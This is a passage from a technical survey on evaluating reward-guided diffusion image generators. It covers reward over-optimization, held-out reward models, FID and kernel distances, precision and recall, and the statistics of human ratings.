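The guiding score overstated the improvement by one point, but the two scores differ by only half a point. Each score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the gap is 0.35 standard deviations, whereas independent errors would have given 0.71. In general, if the two scores' errors correlate at $\rho$, the gap is only a fraction $1-\rho$ of the overstatement. Adding more graders from the same family does not help, because if each one's error correlates at 0.5 with the guide's, each score rises by 1.5 points, and so does their average.

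The example describes selection among ordinary images. Gradient guidance changes the image itself to raise the guide's score, even where that score is wrong, so error could make up much more of the gain. The correlation between graders could also be quite different on the strange images that result.

### DAS: higher unseen rewards at similar guiding reward

*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) introduced DAS, a sampler that aims to draw images from the reward-tilted distribution. It generates several candidate images together, usually 16, and uses the reward gradient to steer each one. From time to time, it copies promising candidates and drops weak ones. The reward's influence starts at zero and grows during sampling.

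The aesthetic score and PickScore each guided DAS in separate runs, with HPSv2 and ImageReward held out. Only ImageReward is outside the CLIP family. Of the two diversity measures, only LPIPS does not use CLIP features.

When PickScore guided Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore rose from 0.220 to 0.256 and ImageReward rose from 0.41 to 1.06. The average LPIPS distance between images barely changed (0.662 to 0.647). On the larger SDXL, ImageReward rose from 0.82 to 1.40 and LPIPS distance also increased. The gains in ImageReward, the most independent grader, therefore support the claim that the images improved.

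Another experiment comes close to comparing methods at matched reward. DAS and the fine-tuning method SEIKO could each query the aesthetic predictor only 1,024 times, and otherwise relied on a learned substitute for it. The better-scoring version of each reached nearly the same aesthetic score, 6.77 for DAS and 6.88 for SEIKO, but ImageReward was 1.25 for DAS and −0.31 for SEIKO. DAS optimizing the aesthetic score slightly less is unlikely to explain such a large difference in ImageReward.

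The comparison with gradient guidance is weaker. Kim, Kim and Park plotted three guidance methods, including manifold projection, as one point each. These methods kept good held-out scores but reached low guiding rewards. Without a sweep of guidance strength, the plot can't show what held-out scores they would have had at the guiding reward DAS reached.

The study also claims a Pareto-optimal trade-off between the aesthetic score and the CLIP score, but a weighted sum of the same two scores guided DAS. The result shows that DAS can optimize two rewards at once. It provides little evidence about exploitation, because both scores guided the images and both rely on CLIP.

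### Null-TTA: when HPSv2 and ImageReward disagree

Text-to-image samplers usually run the model twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. In *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025) proposed Null-TTA, which uses the reward gradient to adjust the numerical representation of the empty prompt. They reasoned that changes to a text representation are more likely to alter an image's meaning than to add meaningless texture. A penalty keeps the representation and the model's predictions near their original values.

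HPSv2, the aesthetic score and PickScore each took a turn as guide. ImageReward never guided, and it was the only grader outside the CLIP family. These are the gains over unguided Stable Diffusion 1.5 when PickScore was the guide, with DNO, a noise-optimization method, for comparison:

| Method | PickScore gain (guide) | HPSv2 gain | Aesthetic gain | ImageReward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | +0.071 | +0.011 | −0.157 | +0.057 |
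| DAS | +0.040 | +0.010 | +0.150 | +0.532 |
| Null-TTA | +0.097 | +0.015 | +0.199 | +0.607 |

Null-TTA has the largest gain in every column, so weaker optimization can't explain its lead. The comparison between DNO and DAS depends heavily on the grader. The two methods are practically tied on HPSv2, which shares its CLIP model with PickScore, but DAS gained 0.53 on ImageReward while DNO gained 0.06. A study that held out only HPSv2 would have missed this difference. The difference was visible in the aesthetic score, even though it also relies on CLIP, because DNO lowered that score below the unguided model's.

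An ablation in the supplement to the CVPR 2026 version has a similar pattern, with HPSv2 as the guide. Loosening the penalty on the empty prompt's representation left the HPSv2 score almost unchanged (0.346 to 0.340), but the ImageReward score fell from 0.741 to 0.303, slightly below the unguided model's.

On SDXL, Null-TTA gained little over DAS except in PickScore, where it reached 0.282 against 0.253. Their ImageReward scores were nearly equal, at 1.276 and 1.260. Gains over unguided SDXL are doubtful because the four scores listed for that model are identical to those listed for unguided Stable Diffusion 1.5 in another experiment, which looks like a copying error.

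That other experiment rewarded small JPEG files. File size is computed without a neural network, so all four reward models were independent of the guiding reward. DNO cut the average file from 81 to 30 kB, and Null-TTA cut it to 34 kB. All four reward models' scores fell under both methods. ImageReward dropped from 0.338 to −1.541 under DNO and to −0.893 under Null-TTA. Some of Null-TTA's advantage may come from compressing the files slightly less.

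### Spectral Evolution Search: five rewards take turns

In *Spectral Evolution Search* (SES), Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) avoided reward gradients. SES splits the starting noise into coarse and fine patterns, freezes the fine ones, and searches over the coarse ones by repeatedly sampling candidates near the best found so far. They argue that gradient methods raise scores by adding fine patterns that people can barely perceive, and that a search over coarse patterns can't do this.

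The main results table for SES is circular by design, because each column gives the score of the reward that the search was optimizing. A cross-reward test provides stronger evidence. The CLIP score, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the aesthetic score each guided the search once, while the other four scored the images. SES led on the guiding reward and generally on the others too, so weaker optimization of the guiding reward does not explain its lead on the others.

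Of the 20 pairings of a guide with a different grader, 12 use two models from the CLIP family. The other eight pair a CLIP-family model with ImageReward, which is the guide in four of them and the grader in the rest.

The competitors in this test were best-of-N and other search methods, but not DNO. Ye and colleagues left DNO out of their main comparisons because its image quality was unstable, and illustrated the problem with sequences of images. In one, PickScore rises from 21.81 to 25.07 over 30 steps while unnatural texture spreads. The sequences show exploitation but have no held-out scores, so it is unknown how DNO's gap compares in size with that of SES.

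### Direct Trajectory Optimization: a gap in standard deviations

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present DTO in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The method directly adjusts the noise predictions at every sampling step through ten rounds of gradient ascent on the reward. After each round, a stabilizer moves the predictions for the noisier half of the steps partway back toward the model's own.

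Most experiments used HPSv2 to guide the images and PickScore, the CLIP score, VQAScore and ImageReward to score them. ImageReward is the most independent of these four scorers, followed by VQAScore, and PickScore is the least independent.

The clearest sign of shared error comes from switching off the stabilizer on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| | HPSv2 (guide) | PickScore | CLIP score | VQAScore | ImageReward |
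|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 23.48 | 20.72 | 28.98 | 70.36 | 0.015 |
| DTO | 40.75 | 23.41 | 30.51 | 79.20 | 0.702 |
| DTO without stabilizer | 44.49 | 23.42 | 26.98 | 71.42 | −0.038 |

Removing the stabilizer made the images visibly noisier, nearly doubled their distance from real photographs, and erased the entire gain in ImageReward, but PickScore did not change. Someone using only PickScore to grade the images would have concluded that the stabilizer reduced the reward somewhat without improving anything.

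On Stable Diffusion 3, Zhang and colleagues also used PickScore and the CLIP score as guides, and ran best-of-10 under every guide. These results let us estimate held-out gaps. If the scores for a prompt are roughly Gaussian, the best of ten images averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so dividing the best-of-10 gain by 1.54 gives the standard deviation. The table shows all gains in standard deviations.

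| Guide | Method | HPSv2 gain | PickScore gain | CLIP score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Best-of-10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| HPSv2 | DTO | 9.2 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| PickScore | Best-of-10 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| PickScore | DTO | 3.6 | 14.5 | 0.6 |
| CLIP score | Best-of-10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| CLIP score | DTO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 |

DTO pushes the guiding score 9 to 14 standard deviations above the base model's average. The gap depends heavily on the held-out grader. With HPSv2 as the guide, it is 4.1 when PickScore is the grader and 8.8 when the CLIP score is.

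PickScore tracked HPSv2 fairly well, with gains 64% as large under best-of-10 and 55% as large under DTO. ImageReward did not track it, rising by 0.164 with best-of-10 and 0.184 with DTO, even though DTO's gain on HPSv2 was six times that of best-of-10. VQAScore rose by 1.0 point with best-of-10 and 1.4 points with DTO. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant on ImageReward or VQAScore. A ceiling on ImageReward is unlikely to explain its similar gains under the two methods, since Ye and colleagues reached 1.79 on FLUX.1 by optimizing it directly, while DTO's images averaged 1.29.

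Zhang and colleagues conclude that DTO's gains do not come from overfitting to the reward. Their results support a milder claim, that DTO improves on the base model, because the full method raised every held-out average when HPSv2 was the guide. The evidence that DTO beats best-of-10 is mixed. On a second set of prompts, best-of-10 had slightly higher VQAScores on both Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL. Most of DTO's extra gain in HPSv2 does not appear in the scores from more independent graders. The results of a small human study on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fall between those from HPSv2 and those from the more independent graders. Two people rated 50 images per method from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.00 for the base model, 3.31 for best-of-10 and 3.60 for DTO. DTO's improvement over the base model was about twice that of best-of-10 by these ratings, and four times by HPSv2.

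The last two rows of the table make it harder to treat CLIP-based reward models as a single family. DTO raised the CLIP score by 9.6 standard deviations but did not raise HPSv2 or PickScore, and best-of-10 did better on both. Reward models derived from CLIP are evidently more likely to share errors, but they do not always do so. HPSv2 and PickScore are more closely related to each other, since both were made by fine-tuning the same CLIP model on human preferences.

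### The full matrix

Guiding with each reward model in turn and scoring the images with all the others is a stronger test than any single held-out score. At least one scoring model should have a different architecture from the rest. Exploiting an error shared by one family of models would raise scores only within that family, whereas a real improvement should raise scores across families. Changing the guide also makes the results less dependent on a lucky choice. For example, DTO looks much better when the guide is HPSv2 than when it is the CLIP score.

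SES reports the complete matrix of guides and graders, but only one of its graders is outside the CLIP family. Null-TTA uses three of its four rewards as guides, DTO uses three of five, and DAS uses two of four in its single-reward tests. Kim used HPSv2, the aesthetic score and the CLIP score as both guides and graders. Kim also graded with two rewards that never served as guides, PickScore and ImageReward, and with GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are present.

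If the matrix is used to judge a remedy, it should also include plain guidance at several strengths, so that held-out scores can be compared at the same guiding reward. It also needs a best-of-N row for each guide to show how large a gap ordinary selection produces.

Graders that are not preference models can fill the remaining gap. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) selects images with a reward model but grades them with each benchmark's own tools: an object detector, a BLIP-based question-answering model, and GPT-4o. The choice of grader still depends on which reward model selected the images, because the BLIP-based model would be a poor check on images selected by ImageReward.

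Readers can judge whether a held-out reward model is independent only if the paper gives details of the reward models it uses. *ReCAST* (2026), a fine-tuning study, lists each reward model's architecture, checkpoint or underlying model, and output range, and labels it as training or held-out. *Distribution-Based Regularization* goes further by striking through the "held-out" scores in its table for a competing method that had trained on PickScore and closely related rewards.

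## Fréchet Inception Distance and other distribution metrics

Distribution metrics compare one set of images with another, so they can detect the loss of variety that a reward model misses. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the generated images, taken together, are more like the reference images.

### From images to a distance

FID compares features rather than pixels. Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers just before it picks a class, and these numbers are the image's features. For each set of images, a researcher computes the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance is

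$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \text{Tr}\,\Sigma_g + \text{Tr}\,\Sigma_r - 2\,\text{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g\Sigma_r}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, $r$ marks the reference set, $g$ marks the generated set, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term grows when the average image changes, for example when guidance makes every picture bluer. The other three terms together grow when the variety changes, for example when images become alike.

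FID is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians that have the same means and covariances as the real and generated features. If the features are Gaussian, this is also the distance between the feature distributions themselves.

Software details also affect FID. Image-resizing functions in common libraries often introduce aliasing (jagged artifacts), and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that inconsistent processing can produce vastly different scores. FID values from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same code and reference images.

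### Why small samples raise FID

Even a perfect model usually gets an FID above zero, because the mean and covariance of a finite sample differ a little from the true ones. These errors tend to add to the distance instead of canceling out. For a single Gaussian feature, and a reference set whose statistics are known exactly, the average excess from $n$ generated images is about

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2 + \tfrac12\,\sigma_r\sigma_g}{n}$$

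where $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the generated and reference features. The $\sigma_g^2$ part comes from the error in the mean, and the other part comes from the error in the standard deviation.

The problem is much worse with many features, because the number of covariances to estimate grows with the square of the number of features, $d$. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that the excess can grow as $d^2/n$. With 2,048 features, $d^2$ is about 4.2 million, while $n$ is usually 50,000 images. This is a worst case, but the excess was also visible on real ImageNet models. In some settings, even with 300,000 images, the usual estimate was noticeably higher than corrected estimates.

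Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the excess in FID differs between generators, so it can distort comparisons. When they plotted FID against $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images, they got straight lines with very different slopes. They also trained two networks with the same architecture, and which one had the better FID depended on $n$.

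In the formula for one feature, the excess grows with $\sigma_g$. This suggests plain guidance gets a smaller penalty when it has made its images alike than a remedy that restores their variety. Small samples may therefore hide part of a remedy's benefit.

Researchers can also correct for the excess by extending the straight line to $1/n = 0$, which estimates the FID for an infinite number of images. In the simplest version, a researcher splits the images into two groups, one twice as large as the other, then doubles the larger group's FID and subtracts the smaller group's, which exactly cancels an excess proportional to $1/n$. Chen and colleagues developed a higher-order version that needs 10,000 images to match the accuracy of Chong and Forsyth's method with 50,000.

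Extrapolation is less promising for the one or two thousand images that most guidance papers use, according to a survey by Lee and Lee. With $n$ images and $d$ features, the worst-case error after the simple correction contains a term $d^3/n^2$, which is larger than the original $d^2/n$ whenever $n < d$.

### The reference set decides what FID measures

Guidance is supposed to change the images, so a greater distance from the reference set can be a sign of success. Whether it is depends on what the reference set contains. An example with a single feature makes this clear, because FID then reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations:

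$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose the unguided model produces all kinds of birds, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The user wants one species, whose real photographs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The broad reference set contains all birds, and the target set contains only the requested species.

| Generated images | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance to broad set | Distance to target set |
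|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Guided halfway | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Guided perfectly | 2 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Right mean, little variety | 2 | 0.1 | 7.61 | 0.16 |
| Overshoot | 5 | 0.1 | 28.61 | 9.16 |

The distance to the broad set rises with each row of the table, both when guidance succeeds and when it overshoots and does damage. By that measure, using no guidance is best, and any remedy that weakens guidance looks like an improvement. The distance to the target set falls to zero when guidance succeeds, then rises after the overshoot to more than it was without guidance. Only this distance therefore separates success from damage.

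The fourth row shows that the target distance can be low even when the images are nearly the same. Nearly all the variety within the species has gone, but the distance is only 0.16. It could not exceed 0.25 even if every image were identical, because the species varies so little to begin with.

A target set also has to exist, as it does for a bird species but not for an aesthetic score.

### The bird benchmark

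Lee and Lee used both kinds of reference set in a July 2026 study. They chose 143 bird species that fall within 30 of ImageNet's bird classes. The model's own class conditioning steered images toward the broad class, such as hummingbird, and the gradient of a bird classifier steered them toward a species, such as the ruby-throated hummingbird. A separate classifier measured how often the images showed the right species. Each model made 64 images per species, or 9,152 images, at each guidance strength.

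Parent FID is the distance to ImageNet, and Child FID is the distance to a collection of bird photographs. Lee and Lee interpret a rising Parent FID with a falling Child FID as successful guidance, and a rise in both as damage.

They compared base models instead of remedies, with the same form of plain guidance throughout. DiT predicts the noise in an image, JiT predicts the clean image, and SiT and PixelFlow predict the difference between the two, called the velocity. Three of the models had a guidance strength at which the accuracy was about 26.6%:

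| Model | Predicts | Parent FID | Child FID, unguided | Child FID at 26.6% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | noise | 6.7 | 42.8 | 38.1 |
| SiT | velocity | 8.2 | 41.6 | 34.7 |
| JiT-H | clean image | 6.9 | 41.0 | 32.9 |

Parent FID slightly favors DiT, but Child FID favors JiT-H by 5.2 points. JiT-H already led by 1.8 points without species guidance, so about two thirds of the gap appeared under guidance.

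PixelFlow shows overshooting most clearly, although it never reached 26.6% accuracy. Its Child FID fell from 44.1 without guidance to 36.2 at a strength of 2, then rose to 47.7 at a strength of 5, which is worse than without guidance. Its Parent FID rose throughout, from 6.3 to 11.7 to 28.2. Accuracy dropped only from 20.1% to 18.1% between strengths of 2 and 5, so it barely reflected how much FID had worsened. JiT-H's Child FID rose much less, from 30.6 at a strength of 8 to 31.4 at 10.

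DiT is a harder case for Lee and Lee's rule. As guidance strength rose from 0.1 to 0.5, accuracy increased from 26.7% to 29.6%, Parent FID more than doubled to 14.2, and Child FID fell slightly to 36.7. By the rule, guidance was succeeding, but the strongest setting produced the repeated poses and uniform dark backgrounds described earlier. Lee and Lee call this Child FID stagnant and reasonably treat it as a sign of trouble, but they needed the images to show what was wrong.

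### How far to trust the bird results

Lee and Lee define Child FID as the distance between images of one species and photographs of the same species, but they compute it by pooling all of the generated images and comparing them with about 90,000 photographs of 525 species. The score would therefore be the same if guidance made no mistakes or if it swapped two species, producing perfect swans when asked for penguins and vice versa. Even flawless images of the 143 requested species would not score zero, because the reference set contains 382 others.

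The collectors also cropped the photographs so that the bird fills at least half of the picture, so guidance that made birds larger in the frame could lower Child FID without making them more realistic. Computing the score separately for each species would be a stricter test, but 64 images are far too few to estimate the covariances of 2,048 features.

The Parent FID values of 5 to 9 seem too low for bird pictures measured against all thousand classes of ImageNet, so the reference set may be narrower than Lee and Lee's description implies.

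The models differ in more than what they predict. JiT-H has 953 million parameters and works directly on pixels, while DiT has 675 million and works on a compressed version of the image. DiT and SiT offer the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture, size and training data, although they use different samplers. Their gap at matched accuracy is 3.5 points. Size is unlikely to explain JiT's advantage, because a version with 131 million parameters reached a Child FID of 31.3, compared with 36.7 for DiT at its best. Working on pixels does not explain it either, since PixelFlow also works on pixels and had the worst result.

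Each setting was run with only one random seed. Chong and Forsyth repeated FID measurements 50 times on several models and found standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.06 with 50,000 images. For 9,152 images this would be roughly 0.1 to 0.14, so random variation in the sampled images probably does not explain gaps of 3 to 5 points. The models also ranked in the same order with two other guidance methods and on a second benchmark with 34 butterfly species.

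The design would suit a study of remedies even better, because these differences in architecture wouldn't matter if plain guidance and the remedy used the same base model.

### Precision and recall

FID combines realism and variety in one number, while precision and recall measure them separately. Lee and Lee's version draws a ball around each real photograph in feature space, just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest real neighbor. A generated image counts as realistic if it lies inside the ball of the real photograph nearest to it, and precision is the share of generated images that do. For recall, the balls go around the generated images, and the score is the share of real photographs that fall inside. A model that repeatedly produces one excellent picture would have high precision and very low recall.

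On the bird benchmark, DiT had the highest precision of any model, at 0.24 under the gentlest guidance, but its recall never rose above about 0.49. JiT-H had a precision of about 0.17 to 0.19, and its recall reached 0.59. Lee and Lee take DiT's high precision and low recall as a sign that its outputs are repetitive, which they attribute to noise prediction.

The smaller JiT models complicate that explanation. They also predict the clean image, but recall was only 0.37 for the smallest and 0.49 for the mid-sized one. The smallest JiT therefore covered less of the variety in the real images than DiT, even though it had a much better Child FID. Recall seems to depend at least as much on model size as on what the model predicts.

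Precision and recall also showed little of PixelFlow's collapse. Its Child FID improved from 44.1 to 36.2 and then worsened to 47.7, while its precision slipped from 0.21 to 0.19 and its recall stayed between 0.40 and 0.42. For DiT, Child FID kept improving while precision and recall both fell. A study that reported only Child FID, or only precision and recall, would have missed one of the two failures.

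### CMMD and other kernel distances

FID can miss differences that leave the means and covariances unchanged. Suppose a generator produces only two images, equally often, with feature values of 1.5 and 2.5. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 0.5, the same as those of the target species in the earlier example, so the distance is zero.

Kernel distances avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing images in pairs. A kernel $k$ gives the similarity of two images, and the squared distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

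$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are generated images and $y$ and $y'$ are reference images. If the two sets have the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. CMMD uses features from CLIP and a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2}$, which is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for very different ones. The width $h$ sets how different two images must be to count as dissimilar. *AtteConDA* (2026) writes out the estimator, which leaves out each image's comparison with itself. This removes the upward bias that FID has in small samples.

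With a kernel width of 0.5, the generator that makes two images has an MMD² of 0.044, compared with 0.449 for the unguided model. At this width, MMD² detects a difference that FID misses entirely. A very wide kernel responds almost entirely to the difference in means, so the two-image generator would score close to zero. A narrow kernel stops registering further separation once the sets no longer overlap. If the mean in the earlier overshoot example moved from 5 to 10, FID would rise from 9.16 to 64.16, but MMD² would stay at 1.54.

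An older kernel distance, KID, uses Inception features and a polynomial kernel. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of metrics for medical images, describes KID as far more reliable than FID for small samples. Chong and Forsyth suggest that few researchers adopted KID because its results vary a lot from sample to sample. *M3-Score* also reports that CMMD's developers showed FID can contradict human ratings, fail to reflect gradual improvement, and get better when images become distorted. CMMD behaved consistently in the same tests.

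CMMD still depends on its reference set. In *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) changed the sampler so that rare kinds of images appear more often. They point out that CMMD penalizes this change even when it works as intended, because the images no longer follow the reference distribution. On the DiT model, their method raised CMMD from 0.550 to 0.609 and a measure of variety from 13.45 to 13.86. On Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, however, CMMD fell slightly.

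Large rises in CMMD were more informative. One competing method reached a CMMD of 3.138 on DiT, and Li and colleagues describe its images as too noisy to use. Class accuracy did not distinguish this method from another competitor with a CMMD of 0.753, because a classifier recognized the requested class in 74.5% of the images from each.

Another drawback of CMMD is that it is not an independent check when the guiding reward is also built on CLIP, as PickScore is. CMMD could overstate the damage if guidance moves the CLIP features more than it changes the visible image, or understate it if guidance damages the image in ways that CLIP features do not capture.

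### Which features to use

The main historical evidence against Inception features comes from Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They collected 207,000 judgments from more than 1,000 paid participants on images from 41 generative models. Participants saw one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. The researchers rated a model as more realistic the more often participants misjudged its images.

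FID did not match these judgments well. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and tied for first on the other, but generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, often had better FID scores. Greater variety in the GANs' images did not explain the difference.

Stein and colleagues traced much of the problem to Inception-v3. They mapped which parts of an image influenced the distance and found that the important regions were mostly outside the face in pictures of people, and mainly a single object in bedrooms. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, resolved the disagreement with human judgments, while CLIP features worked less well. Changing the formula made little difference, since FID's formula, its extrapolated version and the kernel distance gave almost identical rankings of the models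 with any one set of features.

These results concern ordinary generation by models from 2023 or earlier. Reward guidance may cause different damage, including changes in texture and color, so DINOv2 may track human judgment less well there. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that networks trained for recognition become insensitive to texture, sharpness and local coherence, and that versions of FID based on CLIP and DINO share this weakness. If so, they could miss the fine artifacts that reward gradients tend to add.

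*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that FID's behavior depends on the reference dataset, and that using a kernel distance or DINOv2 features did not eliminate the effect. The shape of the reference data explained even more of the variation with DINOv2 than with Inception.

DINOv2 also comes in several versions, which give distances on different scales. *GPIC* (2026) tried eight of them on the same five models. Versions with registers, extra inputs that reduce artifacts in the features, gave lower distances for the small, base and large networks. The rankings of the five models mostly agreed across versions, with a concordance of 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1. But because the distances themselves differ, a DINOv2 distance means little unless the paper states which version it used.

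Even with better features, FID would not be a substitute for the KL divergence used in theory. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averaged the predictions of several diffusion models at each sampling step. Averaging generally improved training loss and likelihood but did not consistently improve FID. Likelihood is closely related to KL, so a remedy that comes close to the best possible curve in theory might not have the best FID.

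### Matched reward in fine-tuning

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (October 2026) shows how to compare remedies with a distribution metric at a fixed reward. Its method, DFR, adds to the reward a bonus that depends on the whole set of generated images. In one version, the bonus is larger for images far from the current model's other images, which encourages variety, and smaller for images far from the original model's images, which limits drift.

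The baseline was a KL penalty at several weights. For each run, the researchers took the first checkpoint that reached a chosen reward, and a setting counted only if all three of its random seeds got there. They then generated 64 images for each of 256 prompts and measured the Fréchet distance from the original model's images, one prompt at a time. The diversity score is the average difference between images for the same prompt, using DreamSim, a measure trained to match human judgments of similarity. These are the results for a reward based on rendering text correctly, at a score of 0.96:

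| Method | Drift (Inception features) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 219.1 | 0.128 |
| KL penalty, weight 4 | 138.0 | 0.185 |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| DFR with kernel distance | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| DFR with Fréchet distance | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| DFR with DreamSim diversity | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The choice of baseline makes a large difference even at matched reward. The kernel version of DFR has 43% less drift than the KL penalty with weight 2, but only 9% less than the KL penalty with weight 5. Comparing it with only the weaker penalty would have greatly overstated its benefit.

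The benefit also varied with the task and the reward level. On GenEval, the three DFR versions had drifts of 111.0 to 114.6 at a score of 0.95, about the same as the 113.2 of the best KL setting. At a score of 0.96, only one KL setting qualified, and its drift was 119.9, compared with 110.8 to 114.5 for DFR. DFR had higher diversity at both scores.

Measuring each prompt separately avoids the pooling problem in the bird benchmark, because images that suit one prompt can't make up for missing variety in another prompt's images. However, each distance is then computed from a very small sample, 64 images with 2,048 features, so the scores are far higher than ordinary FID values and useful only for comparing methods within the study.

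DFR can also lead to a new form of circular evaluation. If a method trains on a distance between image sets, a low value of that distance shows only that the training worked. The Fréchet version of DFR trains on features from three networks, including CLIP, so the researchers report drift with Inception and DINOv2 instead. The DreamSim version trains on features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, so the researchers strike out its DINOv2 results and do not count them as wins or losses.

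This rule covers related networks but not related formulas. The Fréchet version trains on one Fréchet distance and is evaluated on another, so an improvement in means and covariances under one network could carry over to the other. The kernel version helps check for this because it uses a different formula and no feature network, and works directly on the compressed images inside Stable Diffusion. It tied with the Fréchet version on every measure of drift, so the shared formula probably gave the Fréchet version little or no advantage.

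## Human ratings and AI judges

Reward models and distribution metrics are substitutes for human judgment, so many studies also ask people to judge the images. Some instead use AI judges, which are general-purpose models that can answer questions about images. The result depends on the question asked, the number of prompts and how much reward each method reached.

### Comparing images and rating them

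In a paired comparison, a rater sees two images for the same prompt and picks the better one. A method's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties usually counting as half a win. In an absolute rating, the rater scores each image on a scale, such as 1 to 5.

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparisons are easier for raters and more consistent, but that a method can win just because its opponent is weak. This matters for remedies because the opponent is often an image so degraded by reward exploitation that almost anything would beat it. Absolute ratings avoid this problem but are noisier.

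More specific wording reduces noise in ratings. In a pilot with 200 images, Otani and colleagues first asked about quality in general terms, then asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real and gave each answer a specific label. Agreement between raters rose from 0.18 to 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Careless raters can also make a loss of realism look smaller than it is. Real photographs scored 0.97 points higher on realism than Stable Diffusion images when the paid online workers were loosely screened, and 1.93 points higher when the platform had selected the workers for good performance.

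Few early papers gave enough detail to check for such problems. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers. Twenty included human evaluation, four of those gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported how well raters agreed.

The question can also change the winner. Otani and colleagues asked separately about realism and about the match between image and caption, using 1,000 captions and three raters per image:

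| | Realism | Match to caption | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 | 0.82 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | 4.78 | 0.76 |

GLIDE's images rate higher than LAFITE's on realism but lower on how well they match the prompt. LAFITE's training used CLIP, and its images have a higher CLIP score than real photographs, although people found them the least realistic.

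Rating images for realism is the most direct test of a remedy. Overall preference may matter more to users, but it also depends on taste and prompt match. For example, someone who likes vivid color may prefer an oversaturated picture.

### How uncertain a win rate is

If a method wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. For a win rate of 55.75% from 400 judgments, the margin is 4.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50.9% to 60.6%. (Ties that count as half a win narrow this a little.)

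Judgments are rarely independent, though. Several people who see the same pair of images tend to agree, because one image may be obviously better. If each prompt receives $m$ judgments with a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If the 400 judgments came from ten people on each of 40 prompts, with a correlation of 0.1, the margin would grow to 6.7 points and the result would no longer rule out an even split. Using the same raters repeatedly has a similar effect, since each person brings the same tastes to every pair.

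A large number of ratings can come from only a few people and prompts. *FestDPO* (2026), a study of fast image generators, collected 9,600 ratings by asking 15 people two questions about each of 320 images. The images came from four methods, so they covered only 80 prompts. All 15 people gave the new method the highest average, so one or two unusual raters can't explain the result. However, the raters were collaborators, lab members and friends.

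Otani and colleagues say in one passage that a stable ranking of their four models needs more than 100 prompts, and in another that it needs more than 500. Using too few raters can also give misleading results. When they drew only a few ratings per image from a pool of 60, Stable Diffusion's images sometimes appeared to match their captions better than real photographs did.

Win rates also depend on what counts as a win. *RADIANCE* (2026) reports both the share of all votes its method won and the share of prompt categories in which it won a majority. A method with 55% of the votes in every category would score 55% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

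### Two ways to restrain noise optimization

The most detailed human evidence on a remedy comes from noise optimization. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DNO, the method in several earlier comparisons. DNO adjusts both the starting noise and the fresh noise that the sampler adds at each step.

DNO penalizes only unlikely noise, because a diffusion model can make large errors on noise that it would almost never encounter in training, such as a vector of zeros. To detect unusual noise, DNO cuts it into $m$ short pieces $z_i$ and checks their mean and covariance:

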